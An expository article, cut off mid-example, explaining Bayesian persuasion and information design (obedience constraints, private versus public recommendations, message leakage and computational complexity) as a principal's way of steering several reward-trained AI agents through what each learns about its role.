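# Bayesian persuasion of several AI agents: when trained agents follow recommendations about their roles

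## What is Bayesian persuasion, and how can information alone steer an agent?

Bayesian persuasion is a model from economic theory in which one party influences another's decision only by controlling what the other learns. Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011) proved in *Bayesian Persuasion* that this can often work even on a fully rational person who knows that the other side chose the information to sway her. Economists have since applied the model to school grades, bank stress tests, police patrols and routing software. The name refers to Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability given new evidence, which the model assumes the persuaded party applies without error.

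The principal knows a fact that the agent does not, called the state, and decides what to tell the agent about it. The agent hears the message and then acts in pursuit of its own payoff. Most papers call the two "sender" and "receiver". The state can be anything that affects the agent's payoff, such as whether a defendant is guilty or what position the agent itself is in. Suppose several AI agents share a task, each trained to raise its own reward, and only the principal knows who works first or whose contribution will decide the result. The principal can change what the agents find worth doing by choosing what each one hears about its role, without changing how they are rewarded.

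The more familiar way to steer a self-interested agent is to pay it. *Algorithmic Information Structure Design*, Dughmi's survey for computer scientists, describes two options, providing incentives and influencing beliefs. *Bayesian Persuasion and Information Design* (Kamenica, 2019) adds a third, making the desired outcome easier to reach, and contrasts information design with mechanism design, the branch of economics that studies how to set up incentives. A mechanism designer chooses the rules of the game and takes as given who knows what, while an information designer does the reverse. In Kamenica and Gentzkow's model, the principal cannot pay the agent or affect its payoff in any other way, so it can influence the agent only through beliefs.

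### The order of moves

Both parties start with the same probabilities for the possible states. This shared starting belief is the prior. The moves then follow a fixed order:

1. The principal chooses a disclosure rule, which gives, for each state, the probabilities of the messages it will send. It makes the rule known to the agent.
2. Chance draws the state according to the prior.
3. The principal sends a message, drawn with the probabilities that the rule assigns to that state.
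4. The agent revises its belief and takes the action with the highest expected payoff for itself. Both parties collect their payoffs.

The agent's revised belief is the posterior. Write $\mu_0(s)$ for the prior probability of state $s$, and $\varphi(m \mid s)$ for the probability that the rule sends message $m$ in state $s$. Bayes' rule then gives the posterior after message $m$:

$$\mu(s \mid m) = \frac{\varphi(m \mid s)\,\mu_0(s)}{\sum_{s'} \varphi(m \mid s')\,\mu_0(s')}$$

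Dughmi stresses that in Bayesian persuasion, a message gets its meaning only from the rule that generates it. If a teacher writes "excellent" about every student, the word doesn't change what a rational reader believes about any of them.

### The recommendation letter

Kamenica and Gentzkow illustrate the model with a prosecutor and a judge. Dughmi recast their example as a recommendation letter, and papers on learning agents have used that version.

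A professor (the principal) writes letters for graduating students, and an employer (the agent) decides whether to hire each one. One third of the students are strong and two thirds are weak. The professor knows which students are strong, but the employer knows only the proportions. The employer gets +1 for hiring a strong student, −1 for hiring a weak one and 0 for not hiring. The professor gets 1 for every hire, strong or weak.

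If the professor says nothing, the employer knows only that each student is strong with probability 1/3. Hiring would yield the employer 1/3 − 2/3 = −1/3 on average, so the employer hires nobody and both parties get 0. If the professor reports honestly, the employer hires the strong third, and each party gets an average of 1/3 per student.

The professor can do better by recommending every strong student and, by coin toss, half of the weak ones. Strong students make up 1/3 of all students and recommended weak students make up 2/3 × 1/2 = 1/3, so a recommended student is strong with probability 1/2. Hiring such a student brings the employer 0 on average, the same as not hiring. If the employer resolves the tie in the professor's favour, it hires two thirds of all students, so on average the professor gets 2/3 and the employer gets 0.

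Papers treat this tie differently. Kamenica and Gentzkow assume that an indifferent agent does what the principal prefers. In *Information Design in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Lin, Li and colleagues (2023) instead have the professor recommend weak students with probability 1/2 − ε, for some small ε. The professor's payoff is then 2/3 − 2ε/3 and the employer's is 2ε/3, so the employer gains slightly by complying. The last row of the table uses ε = 0.05.

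| Disclosure rule | Chance that a recommended student is strong | Share of students hired | Professor's payoff | Employer's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Silence | no recommendations | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Honesty | 1 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| All strong students, half of the weak | 1/2 | 2/3 | 2/3 | 0 |
| All strong students, 45% of the weak | 0.526 | 0.633 | 0.633 | 0.033 |

Recommending more than half of the weak students would push the chance that a recommended student is strong below 1/2, and the employer would then hire no one. For a general prior $p_0$ of at most 1/2, *Information and Contract Design for Repeated Interactions between Agents with Misaligned Incentives* (Sreenivas and Larson, 2026) gives the optimal rate of recommending weak students as $p_0/(1-p_0)$. In the original courtroom example, the prior probability of guilt is 0.3, so the prosecutor's optimal investigation incriminates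 3/7 of the innocent. The judge then convicts 60% of defendants, despite knowing that 70% of all defendants are innocent.

Suppose the professor in this example could pay the employer but could not write letters. The employer loses 1/3 on average by hiring a random student, so a payment of 1/3 per hire would make it willing to hire everyone, and the professor would keep 2/3 per student. The letters earn the professor the same 2/3 without any payment. Sreenivas and Larson also study combining information with payment, letting the principal charge a share of the agent's reward in return for its information. In the letter example, charging a share cannot raise the professor's best payoff, because the optimal letters leave the employer no reward to share.

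### Commitment

This works only if the employer can rely on the professor to follow the announced rule. When writing about a particular weak student, the professor always does better by recommending them. If the professor recommended every weak student while the employer still trusted the rule, the employer would lose an average of 1/3 per student. A rational employer foresees this temptation and ignores the letters.

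This problem disappears if we assume commitment, meaning that the principal fixes its disclosure rule in advance, makes it known and keeps to it. Game theorists call costless communication without commitment cheap talk. Wolitzky (2024), in *Lecture 4*, notes that every cheap-talk game has an equilibrium in which messages carry no information. The agent ignores what it hears, so the principal has no reason to make its messages informative. When the principal wants the same action in every state, as the professor does, this is the only kind of equilibrium, so the professor's entire 2/3 depends on commitment.

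Kamenica and Gentzkow give several examples where it is reasonable to assume that the principal can commit to a rule. American prosecutors have a legal duty to disclose evidence that favours the accused, researchers must register the design of a clinical trial before they enrol anyone, and schools can have a known grading policy. Dughmi offers a justification better suited to software: an automated principal can publish its source code, and agents can use statistical tests to check that the messages match it. A principal that deals with agents over a long period may also keep to its rule to protect its reputation. Commitment therefore looks easier to arrange for a program than for a person, although publishing a rule does not ensure that an agent understands it. Where commitment fails, the theory still gives an upper bound on what the principal can gain, since Kamenica and Gentzkow prove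 that no other form of communication between the same parties would leave the principal better off.

### The obedience constraint

In the letter example each message amounts to advice: hire, or do not hire. A message that names an action for the agent to take is a recommendation. A rational agent follows it when, given what the recommendation implies about the state, no other action has a higher expected payoff. Let $u(a,s)$ be the agent's payoff from action $a$ in state $s$. An agent told to take action $a$ is content to do so if, for every alternative $a'$,

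$$\sum_s \mu(s \mid a)\,u(a,s) \;\ge\; \sum_s \mu(s \mid a)\,u(a',s)$$

Now replace the posterior $\mu(s \mid a)$ by its expression from Bayes' rule. The denominator is the overall probability of hearing the recommendation $a$. It is positive and the same on both sides, so it cancels, leaving

$$\sum_s \mu_0(s)\,\varphi(a \mid s)\,\bigl[u(a,s) - u(a',s)\bigr] \;\ge\; 0 \quad \text{for every } a'$$

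This inequality is the obedience constraint. It depends only on the prior, the disclosure rule and the agent's payoffs, so a principal who knows these can check it before sending any message.

Suppose the professor recommends strong students with probability $p$ and weak ones with probability $q$. The constraint for "hire" is $\tfrac{1}{3}p - \tfrac{2}{3}q \ge 0$, or $q \le p/2$. The professor wants to maximize the probability of a hire, $\tfrac{1}{3}p + \tfrac{2}{3}q$, so the best choice is $p = 1$ and $q = 1/2$. The constraint for "do not hire" then holds because every student without a recommendation is weak. In the general problem, the principal's expected payoff and the obedience constraints are also weighted sums of the probabilities $\varphi(a \mid s)$, with known weights. As Dughmi sets out, the best rule therefore solves a linear program, a standard type of optimization problem.

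An agent's obedience margin is how much it expects to lose by departing from a recommendation. The employer's margin on "hire", its expected loss from turning down a recommended student, is 1 with honest letters, 0 under the optimal rule, and about 0.053 when the professor recommends 45% of the weak students.

The margin is zero because the professor's rule is optimal. If the employer strictly preferred to hire after a recommendation, the professor could recommend a few more weak students and still get them all jobs. More generally, Kamenica and Gentzkow show that, apart from some degenerate cases, an optimal rule leaves the agent indifferent between two actions whenever it leaves the agent unsure of the state. A perfectly rational agent that breaks ties in the principal's favor will still follow the recommendation, but any other agent might not.

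### Why recommendations are enough

A real letter can contain far more than "hire" or "do not hire", but the principal gains nothing from the extra detail. Suppose that, under any disclosure rule, the principal merges all the messages that lead the agent to the same action into one message naming that action. The agent's belief after the merged message is a weighted average of its beliefs after the original ones. Since the action was best under each of those beliefs, and expected payoffs are linear in beliefs, it is also best under their average. The agent therefore follows the recommendation, the same actions occur in the same states, and both parties' payoffs are unchanged.

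For instance, suppose the professor writes "outstanding" about half of the strong students, "good" about the other strong students and a quarter of the weak ones, and nothing about the rest. After "outstanding", the employer is certain that the student is strong. After "good", the chance that the student is strong is 1/2, because the strong and weak students called "good" each make up 1/6 of all students. The employer hires in both cases. If the professor had written "hire" about both groups instead, the chance that a student in them was strong would have been 2/3, and the employer would have hired the same people.

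Kamenica and Gentzkow compare this step to the revelation principle, a result in mechanism design that lets a designer consider only schemes in which people truthfully report what they know. In his lecture on the Nobel Prize site (2018), Roger Myerson credits several economists with finding that principle independently in the late 1970s. His more general version also covers actions that the agents control. In it, the principal suggests actions and the agents follow the suggestions, which Myerson called "obedience" (MIT OpenCourseWare lecture notes, 2017). In persuasion, the principal designs the agent's information, whereas mechanism design takes it as given. *The Revelation Principle in Multistage Games* (Sugaya and Wolitzky, 2020) shows that the corresponding principle for communication can fail in games of several stages, depending on how strictly one defines equilibrium, but that it holds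 when there is only one agent.

### The best payoff as a concave envelope

Kamenica and Gentzkow also showed how to read the principal's best payoff from a graph. The horizontal axis shows the employer's belief that a student is strong, $\mu$, and the vertical axis shows the professor's payoff. The employer hires when $\mu$ is at least 1/2, so the professor's payoff is 0 below 1/2 and 1 otherwise. At the prior, 1/3, the payoff is 0.

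A disclosure rule splits the prior into several posteriors. Bayes' rule requires only that the posteriors, weighted by how often each occurs, average back to the prior. Any split that meets this condition is possible, and Kamenica and Gentzkow give the rule that produces it. To find what the professor earns from a split into two posteriors, draw a straight line between the two corresponding points on the graph and read its height above the prior.

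Silence leaves the belief at the prior, 1/3, where the graph has height 0. Honesty splits the prior into the beliefs 0 and 1. At the prior, the line from (0, 0) to (1, 1) has height 1/3, which is the professor's payoff from honesty. The optimal rule splits the prior into the belief 0, with probability 1/3, and the belief 1/2, with probability 2/3. The line from (0, 0) to (1/2, 1) is steeper and has height 2/3 at the prior. No line between points on the graph is higher there.

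The principal's highest expected payoff at each prior is given by the concave envelope of the payoff graph, the smallest concave function that is never below it. Here the envelope equals $2\mu$ up to $\mu = 1/2$ and 1 afterwards. Persuasion helps the professor where the envelope lies above the payoff graph, which happens for priors strictly between 0 and 1/2. If the prior is above 1/2, the employer would hire everyone without further information, so the professor should reveal nothing.

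If the principal and agent have identical payoffs, the graph is convex (it bends upwards) and the principal should reveal everything. If one side's gain is always the other's loss, the graph is concave and the principal should reveal nothing. Most cases of interest lie between these extremes, where partial disclosure can be best. The graphical method works only with two or three states, and problems with more states require the linear program. The method is older than the persuasion literature. Kamenica reports that Robert Aumann and Michael Maschler developed it in the 1960s while studying arms control for the United States government, out of concern that American negotiating tactics might reveal the nature of the arsenal.

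### Why a single rational agent never loses by listening

The professor designs the letters entirely for the professor's own benefit, yet the employer does no worse than under silence in any row of the table. This is because an agent that knows the disclosure rule can always ignore the message and take the action it would have taken anyway, so it does something else only when it expects to gain. The same result follows from the shape of the agent's best payoff as a function of its belief. For the employer, this payoff is the larger of 0 and $2\mu - 1$, which is a convex function, and splitting a belief can never lower the average of a convex function.

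The guarantee holds only on average, so the employer still hires some weak students. It also depends on the prior being right and the professor keeping to the rule, and it covers only a single agent. With several agents, a message also changes what the others do, and better information can leave them all worse off.

Under the optimal rule, the professor takes the entire gain from the letters, and the employer does no better than without them. Lin and colleagues observe that an employer who cares about the future might therefore refuse to hire even when the obedience constraint holds, hoping to force the professor to write more honest letters. The standard model rules this out because the agent acts only once.

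### From payoffs to behaviour

The idealized agent described so far knows the prior and the disclosure rule and computes posteriors. AI agents often acquire their behaviour by reinforcement learning, in which a system tries actions, receives numerical rewards and gradually comes to favour the actions that brought more reward. It learns a policy, a function giving the probability of each action in each situation. Policy gradient methods describe the policy by adjustable parameters $\theta$, typically the weights of a neural network, and repeatedly shift them in the direction estimated to raise expected reward. For an agent that hears message $m$ and takes action $a$, that direction is the average of $A(m,a)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid m)$, where $\pi_\theta(a \mid m)$ is the probability of the action and the advantage $A(m,a)$ is how much the action's expected reward exceeds the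 policy's average reward after that message. Actions with above-average reward become more likely and the others less likely. The procedure does not require the agent to know the prior or apply Bayes' rule.

Suppose the employer is such a learner and can adjust only one number, its probability $x$ of hiring a recommended student. Its average reward after a recommendation is $x$ times the obedience margin on "hire", so the average push on $x$ during training is proportional to that margin. With honest letters, the push is strong. When the professor recommends 45% of the weak students, the margin is 0.053 while each hire brings +1 or −1, so the learner needs many hires to distinguish the benefit of obeying from chance. Under the professor's optimal rule, the margin is zero, so there is no average push.

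A learner may also respond to messages in ways that Bayes' rule does not describe. Peng, Driggs-Campbell and Dong (2025), in *Trust-Aware Embodied Bayesian Persuasion for Mixed-Autonomy*, model human drivers who only partly trust a self-driving car's signals. The driver's belief moves a fraction θ of the way from the prior to the correct posterior. They prove that below some threshold of trust, no disclosure rule can change what the driver does. In the letter example, their formula gives a threshold of θ = 1/4, below which even perfectly honest letters lead to no hires. To persuade an employer with θ = 1/2, the professor must recommend only a quarter of weak students instead of half, which lowers the professor's expected payoff from 2/3 to 1/2. The original optimal rule fails for every θ below 1 because it raises a fully trusting employer's belief only just enough to justify hiring.

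Payoffs and beliefs determine whether the obedience constraint holds, but a trained agent must learn through training to act on them and follow the recommendation. Lin and colleagues warn that this may not happen, because two parties that learn together without commitment can settle into the uninformative equilibrium even when informative messages would leave both better off. When does learning produce an agent that follows the recommendations a rational agent would follow, and how large must the margin be before it does?

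## When should each of several agents follow a private recommendation about its role?

An agent in a team may find it harder to decide whether to follow a private recommendation than an agent acting alone would, because its payoff can depend on what its teammates do, and they act on messages it cannot see. We need to know when rational agents would follow such recommendations before we ask whether trained agents do.

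### The critical agent and the backup

Suppose two agents share a task. One is critical, meaning its work decides the result, and the other is a backup. Each agent is equally likely to be critical, and only the principal knows which one is. Each agent either works or rests. Working subtracts 0.6 from an agent's payoff and adds 1 if the agent is critical, so the critical agent gains 0.4 by working and the backup loses 0.6. Resting gives a payoff of 0. The principal wants as many agents as possible to work.

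If the principal says nothing, each agent expects 0.5 − 0.6 = −0.1 from working, so both rest. If the principal tells both agents their roles, the critical agent works and the backup rests.

The principal can do better with private recommendations. It always tells the critical agent to work, and it tells the backup to work with probability $q$ and to rest otherwise. Each agent sees only its own message. An agent is critical and told to work with probability 1/2, and it is the backup and told to work with probability $q/2$. An agent told to work is therefore critical with probability $1/(1+q)$. It is willing to work if this probability is at least 0.6, so $q$ can be at most 2/3. An agent told to rest knows it is the backup and is willing to rest. At $q = 2/3$, an average of 5/3 agents work.

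| Disclosure rule | Average number of workers | Obedience margin on "work" | Agents' combined payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silence | 0 | no recommendations | 0 |
| Full disclosure | 1 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Private, $q = 1/2$ | 1.5 | 0.067 | 0.1 |
| Private, $q = 2/3$ | 1.67 | 0 | 0 |

An agent works only if it assigns probability at least 0.6 to being critical. Since only one agent is critical, no disclosure rule can get more than 1/0.6 = 5/3 agents to work on average. The same limit applies to larger teams with one critical agent. In a team of ten, the principal can therefore tell each of the nine backups to work with probability at most 2/27.

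The principal can still choose how to combine the recommendations. If it draws separately for each of the nine backups, at least one backup works about half the time. If it picks one backup at random in two thirds of cases, a backup works two thirds of the time. Each agent is told to work just as often under either rule, so both rules satisfy the same obedience constraints.

### The constraints for several agents

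In the general problem there are $n$ agents, and the principal sends a list of recommendations $a = (a_1, \dots, a_n)$, one for each. Write $a_{-i}$ for the recommendations to everyone except agent $i$, and $\varphi(a \mid s)$ for the probability that the disclosure rule sends the list $a$ in state $s$. Agent $i$'s payoff $u_i(a_i, a_{-i}, s)$ may depend on everyone's actions. Its obedience constraint for the recommendation $a_i$ is

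$$\sum_{s,\,a_{-i}} \mu_0(s)\,\varphi(a_i, a_{-i} \mid s)\,\bigl[u_i(a_i, a_{-i}, s) - u_i(a_i', a_{-i}, s)\bigr] \;\ge\; 0 \quad \text{for every } a_i'$$

The product $\mu_0(s)\,\varphi(a_i, a_{-i} \mid s)$ is the probability that the state is $s$ and the principal recommends the actions $(a_i, a_{-i})$. The bracket is what agent $i$ gains by obeying instead of switching to $a_i'$, assuming that everyone else obeys. The sum runs over the state and the other agents' recommendations, which agent $i$ cannot see. There is one inequality for each agent, each action the principal might recommend to it and each alternative action. In the role example, the constraint for "work" is $\tfrac12(0.4) - \tfrac12 q(0.6) \ge 0$, which again gives $q \le 2/3$.

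A Bayes correlated equilibrium is a joint distribution of states and actions that satisfies all these constraints and in which the states occur with their prior probabilities. Bergemann and Morris (2016) introduced the concept in *Bayes correlated equilibrium and the comparison of information structures in games* and proved that these equilibria are exactly the outcomes that rational agents can reach under some disclosure rule. The principal can bring about any such outcome by sending the recommendations, provided the agents play the equilibrium in which everyone obeys, but no messages can produce an outcome that violates the constraints.

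With one agent, this is the persuasion problem of Kamenica and Gentzkow. With several agents and only one possible state, it is Robert Aumann's older idea of correlated equilibrium. Fujii (2023), in *Bayes correlated equilibria and no-regret dynamics*, illustrates correlated equilibrium with traffic lights, which tell some drivers to go and others to stop. Fujii also warns that researchers use the name "Bayes correlated equilibria" for several concepts that are not equivalent. In one of them, the agents hold private information that a mediator must ask for, so they need a reason to report it truthfully and to obey the recommendations. The principal in the role example already knows the roles, so its recommendations have to satisfy only the obedience constraints.

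*The Power of Signaling* (2020), a paper on persuasion in games, also describes a weaker constraint, which it attributes to work on recommender systems. Each agent decides whether to follow its recommendations before it sees them, and it must prefer following them to taking one fixed action throughout. In the role example, the limit on $q$ is still 2/3, because the best fixed action is to rest and an agent that follows the rule deviates from resting only when it hears "work".

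An agent's payoff in the role example depends only on its own role and action. Economists call this a setting without externalities. Dughmi and Xu (2016) point out in *Algorithmic Persuasion with No Externalities* that an agent's best choice is then to follow a recommendation that satisfies the constraint, whatever the others do.

This changes if the agents affect each other's payoffs. Suppose each agent gets an extra $b$ when both work. The constraint for "work" becomes

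$$\tfrac12(0.4 + bq) + \tfrac12 q(b - 0.6) \ge 0, \qquad \text{so} \qquad q \le \frac{0.4}{0.6 - 2b}$$

With a bonus of $b = 0.05$, the principal can raise $q$ to 0.8. With a penalty of $b = -0.1$, perhaps because the agents get in each other's way, it must lower $q$ to 0.5. The bonus also makes an agent's obedience depend on whether it expects its partner to obey. At $q = 0.8$, an agent told to work is critical with probability only 0.56, so it rests if it expects its partner to rest regardless of the recommendation. The pair can therefore settle on a worse equilibrium in which both always rest.

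### Private and public messages

A principal that can only make announcements to the whole team cannot get both agents in the role example to work. After any public message, both agents believe that agent 1 is critical with probability $\mu$ and agent 2 with probability $1 - \mu$. Agent 1 works only if $\mu \ge 0.6$ and agent 2 only if $\mu \le 0.4$, and these conditions cannot both hold. Full disclosure always gets one agent to work, so it is an optimal public rule.

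The principal does at least as well with private messages as with public ones, as long as the messages stay private and the agents play the equilibrium it wants, because it can always send everyone the same message. *Multi-Channel Bayesian Persuasion* (2021) extends this argument to every arrangement in which each agent observes some of the principal's channels. The principal doesn't need a separate channel for each agent, since the number of channels it needs grows only with the logarithm of the number of agents.

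The advantage of private messages can be large. Dughmi and Xu give an example in which $n$ agents each gain 1 by acting in a good state and lose 1 by acting in a bad one. The good state has probability $1/(n+1)$, and the principal gets 1 if at least one agent acts. In the good state, the principal tells every agent to act. In the bad state, it tells one randomly chosen agent to act. Given a message to act, the two states are equally likely, so the agent is willing to obey, and the principal always gets 1. With public messages, the agents all act or none do, and the principal gets at most $2/(n+1)$ on average, which is 0.2 for nine agents.

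Public messages can be best when the agents want to act in the same states and gain from acting together. Bergemann and Morris (2019), in *Information Design*, analyse two firms deciding whether to invest, with a government that wants as much investment as possible. Suppose a good state and a bad state are equally likely, and investing earns 0.6 in the good state and loses 1 in the bad state. If each firm gets an extra 0.1 when both invest, the government's best rule sends both firms the same message, and in the bad state they invest together 78% of the time. If each firm loses 0.1 when both invest, the best rule has exactly one firm, chosen at random, invest in the bad state. This requires private messages, because a firm told to invest must not know whether the other firm is investing.

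### When agents compare messages

*On the Tractability of Public Persuasion with No Externalities* (2019) notes that private persuasion assumes agents do not share their messages, but in many applications they do. Suppose the principal in the role example uses the optimal rule, $q = 2/3$, and the two agents show each other their messages. Two thirds of the time, both messages are "work". This pair is equally likely whichever agent is critical, so each agent thinks it is critical with probability 1/2, and both rest. In the remaining third, one message is "work" and the other is "rest", which reveals the roles, and only the critical agent works. The average number of workers falls from 5/3 to 1/3, below the 1 that full disclosure would achieve.

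Comparing messages raises the agents' combined payoff from 0 to about 0.13, because the backup no longer works at a loss, so self-interested agents have a reason to share them if they can. Sharing in one direction is enough to cancel the principal's advantage. If only one agent sees both messages, it rests whenever both are "work", and the average number of workers is 1.

When AI agents share context by reading a common transcript, writing to a shared memory or forwarding their instructions to each other, the principal's messages are public even if it meant them to be private. An agent that sees its partner start work before making its own choice learns what it would have learned from the principal's message to the partner. If the principal cannot keep its messages private, it should design them to be public, which in the role example means disclosing the roles.

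If the agents compare messages with probability $\ell$, regardless of their roles, the average number of workers is $1 + q(1 - 2\ell)$, so private recommendations beat full disclosure when $\ell$ is below 1/2. At $\ell = 1/4$, the rule with $q = 2/3$ still gets 4/3 agents to work on average.

*Bayesian Persuasion with Externalities* (Shaki, Gan and Kraus, 2025) studies an intermediate case called semi-private persuasion. Every agent sees what the principal has recommended to the others, but the principal can also send each agent private information about the state. This private information doesn't help in the role example. When both agents see that the principal has recommended work to both, their average probabilities of being critical add up to 1, so the principal cannot keep both at 0.6 or more.

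With more agents, a principal can sometimes protect its rule against leaks. *Leakage-Robust Bayesian Persuasion* (Haghtalab, Qiao and Yang, 2024) describes a seller who sends private advertisements to three buyers, one of them very sceptical. The seller's best private rule recommends a good product to everyone. It always recommends a bad product to the most trusting buyer, but does so only half the time to the second buyer and one time in a thousand to the sceptic. Since nobody hears "don't buy" about a good product, a single leaked "don't buy" proves that the product is bad. If the sceptic shares its message, the seller's expected payoff from a bad product falls from about 0.9 to 0.002.

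The seller can fix this by making "don't buy" less revealing. When the product is good, the seller tosses a coin for each buyer to decide whether to recommend it. When the product is bad, the seller makes its original recommendations only a quarter as often. The new rule still works after any single leak and earns the seller about 0.22 from a bad product. It also reduces sales of the good product, but Haghtalab and colleagues show that the seller can recover that loss by sometimes revealing outright whether the product is good.

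In general, how much the principal loses by protecting against leaks depends on what it wants. Suppose a rule must hold up when each of $n$ agents sees up to $k$ leaked messages. If each additional follower is worth more to the principal than the last, the principal's payoff can shrink by a factor that grows like $2^k$, up to the order of $n$. If each additional follower is worth less than the last, the factor grows only in proportion to $k$. In the worst cases, on the order of $\log n$ leaks are enough to remove the advantage of private messages. Haghtalab and colleagues also find that once messages can leak, recommendations that only name an action may no longer be optimal.

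### Why information can hurt agents in a game

An agent acting alone never does worse on average by taking a recommendation into account. In a game, however, recommendations can leave an agent worse off even if it ignores its own, because the other agents can still act on theirs.

This can leave everyone worse off, as in a version of the role example where working lowers an agent's payoff by 0.4 and each agent gets 1 whenever its partner works. If neither agent knows its role, each expects 0.5 − 0.4 = 0.1 from its own work, so both work and each gets 1.1 on average. If the principal reveals the roles, the backup rests. An agent then gets 0.6 from its own work when it is critical and 1 from its partner's work when it is the backup, an average of 0.8, which is 0.3 less than when neither knew its role.

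Neither agent could have avoided the loss by ignoring the message. An agent that knows its role expects 0.3 from its own work instead of 0.1, so each agent does better to use the information. But the agent then rests half the time, and its partner loses 0.5 on average as a result. Bergemann and Morris describe a similar case, in which a government that cares only about two firms' total profit may hide information from them because each firm ignores how its investment benefits the other.

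What agents already know also limits the principal. Bergemann and Morris show that more prior information adds obedience constraints and so shrinks the set of outcomes the principal can reach. In the original role example, suppose each agent has a hint about its own role that is right 70% of the time. An agent whose hint is "critical" will work without persuasion. If the hint is "backup", the principal can get an agent that really is the backup to work with probability at most 2/7. The backup then works with probability 0.3 + 0.7 × 2/7 = 1/2, so the average number of workers falls from 5/3 to 3/2. This assumes that the principal sees the hints. If it neither sees them nor asks for them, the average is at most 9/7, or about 1.29.

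*Information Signal Design for Incentivizing Team Formation* (Hssaine and Banerjee, 2018) models agents who choose their own partners and prefer able ones. A principal knows everyone's ability and wants the highest total payoff. If the agents do not know their own abilities and all look alike beforehand, the principal can use public messages to lead them to form the best possible teams. But if each agent knows its own ability, no disclosure rule can improve on disclosing nothing without making some agents worse off.

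### How hard it is to find the best rule

Let $v(a,s)$ be the principal's payoff when the agents take actions $a$ in state $s$. The principal chooses the probabilities $\varphi(a \mid s)$ to maximize

$$\sum_{s,\,a} \mu_0(s)\,\varphi(a \mid s)\,v(a,s)$$

subject to the obedience constraints, with every probability at least 0 and the probabilities in each state adding up to 1. This is a linear program, as it was with one agent. For the two agents in the role example, it has eight unknowns (two states and four possible lists of recommendations) and four obedience constraints.

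The number of constraints grows slowly with the size of the team, but the number of unknowns grows exponentially. A team of ten with one critical agent has 10 × 2¹⁰ = 10,240 unknowns, which a standard solver can handle. A team of twenty has about 21 million, although it has only 40 obedience constraints. If the principal has to rank the agents, Hssaine and Banerjee's program has on the order of $2^n n!$ unknowns for $n$ agents, or about 3.7 billion for ten.

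Without externalities, Dughmi and Xu show how to find the best private rule in polynomial time (time that grows only as a power of the problem's size) if the principal cares only about how many agents follow, or if each additional follower is worth more than the last. If additional followers are worth less and less, they can guarantee about 63% of the best payoff, minus an arbitrarily small loss. They cite a proof by Babichenko and Barman that guaranteeing a larger share is NP-hard, so there is probably no efficient way to do it.

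Public rules are usually harder to compute, even though they achieve less. Dughmi and Xu prove that, with many states, getting within any constant factor of the best public rule is NP-hard, even if the principal only wants as many followers as possible. Shaki and colleagues credit Haifeng Xu with an efficient method for when the number of states is fixed and each agent has two actions.

When agents affect each other's payoffs, efficient methods generally need some special structure. *Algorithmic Information Design in Multi-Player Games* (2021) studies congestion, where each of $N$ agents picks one of $R$ resources and its payoff depends on how crowded that resource is. The full linear program has at least on the order of $R^N$ unknowns, about 3.5 billion for 20 agents and three resources. Tracking only how often each agent gets each recommendation, together with the number of agents using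 that resource, reduces the running time to a polynomial in $N^R$, which is 8,000 here.

Shaki and colleagues simplify the problem by grouping agents into a few types. Agents of the same type have the same payoff function, and other agents care only about how many agents of each type take each action. With twenty agents of one type and two actions, there are then only 21 possible counts, compared with about a million ways to assign an action to each agent. In their example, a drug company tries to persuade a committee whose senior members worry about the agency's reputation and whose junior members worry more about their own. Differences between agents matter even without externalities. If one agent in the role example has a working cost of 0.6 and the other 0.8, the principal can tell the first to work as a backup with probability up to 2/3, but the second with probability only up to 1/4.

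The model also lets groups of agents depart from their recommendations together, which the usual obedience constraints don't rule out. The best rule can be computed in polynomial time if the number of types, the number of actions and the size of the groups that can depart together are all fixed. If the group size can grow with the problem, finding the best rule is NP-hard.

When agents can deviate together, the principal may also have to reveal more. In another of their examples, two agents each choose A, B or C. Each gets 1 if both choose A. If one chooses B and the other C, one gets 10 and the other gets 0, depending on the state, which has two equally likely values. Every other combination gives both −1. The principal wants both to choose A. If it only recommends A, the agents learn nothing about the state, and they do better by switching together to B and C, for an average of 5 each.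 If the principal also reveals the state, the agent that would get 0 refuses to switch, and both stay with A.

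## Can hiding an agent's rank keep a team from settling on the worse equilibrium?

If the obedience constraints hold, universal obedience is an equilibrium, meaning that no agent gains by changing only its own behaviour. But there may be other equilibria. If an agent benefits from working only when its partners also work, it does best to refuse when it expects them to refuse, so the whole team can refuse even though every obedience constraint holds.

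The critical agent and the backup ran this risk once they earned a bonus for working together. A principal can remove the risk by paying one agent enough that it will work whatever the others do, so the others can rely on it. If the principal hides who relies on whom, smaller payments can be enough, and in some cases none are needed.

### The price of ruling out shirking

Suppose two agents share a project, and working costs an agent 1. The project succeeds with probability 0.4 if neither works, 0.6 if one works and 1 if both do. The principal sees only whether the project succeeds, so it can promise bonuses for success but cannot pay for work directly. An agent's work raises the chance of success by 0.4 if its partner works, but only 0.2 if its partner does not.

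With a bonus of 2.5, an agent whose partner works raises its expected bonus by 0.4 × 2.5 = 1 by working, which just covers the cost. (Here and below, a slightly larger bonus makes the agent strictly prefer to work.) So if the principal offers both agents 2.5, both working is an equilibrium. But an agent whose partner shirks raises its expected bonus by only 0.5 by working, so both shirking is also an equilibrium. The agents are worse off when both shirk, with 1 each instead of 1.5.

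Winter (2003), in *Incentives and Discrimination*, looked for the cheapest bonuses that make working the only equilibrium. In this example, one agent needs a bonus of 5, which makes it willing to work even alone because 0.2 × 5 = 1. The other agent knows this, so it needs only 2.5, and the total is 7.5. One agent therefore gets twice as much as the other, although they are identical. Winter shows that the principal has to pay every agent differently exactly when production has increasing returns, which here means that each additional worker adds more than the one before.

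### Hiding the rank

Winter's agents know each other's bonuses, so each knows which others it can count on to work. In *Rank Uncertainty in Organizations*, Halac, Lipnowski and Rappoport (2021) let the principal make its offers privately. The cheapest scheme then pays identical agents the same and leaves each unsure of its rank, meaning its place in the order in which agents can count on each other.

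Suppose each agent thinks it is equally likely to be first or second, and counts on its partner to work only if the partner is first. It then expects its own work to raise the chance of success by (0.2 + 0.4)/2 = 0.3, so it needs a bonus of 1/0.3, or about 3.33. The two bonuses total 6.67 instead of 7.5. The total is lower because uncertainty about rank reduces the bonus for an agent that would otherwise expect no help (from 5 to 3.33) by more than it increases the bonus for an agent that would otherwise count on help (from 2.5 to 3.33).

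Offering both agents 3.33 is not enough, because an agent that expects its partner to shirk would still gain only 0.67 by working. Somebody must occasionally get an offer of 5. Halac and colleagues arrange this with numbered messages:

1. The principal draws a whole number from 0 to $m-1$ and picks one agent at random as the leader. The other is the follower.
2. It tells the leader the number plus 1 and the follower the number plus 2, without telling either which it is.
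3. It offers a bonus of 5 to an agent that hears 1, a bonus of 2.5 to an agent that hears $m+1$, and 3.33 to an agent that hears anything else.

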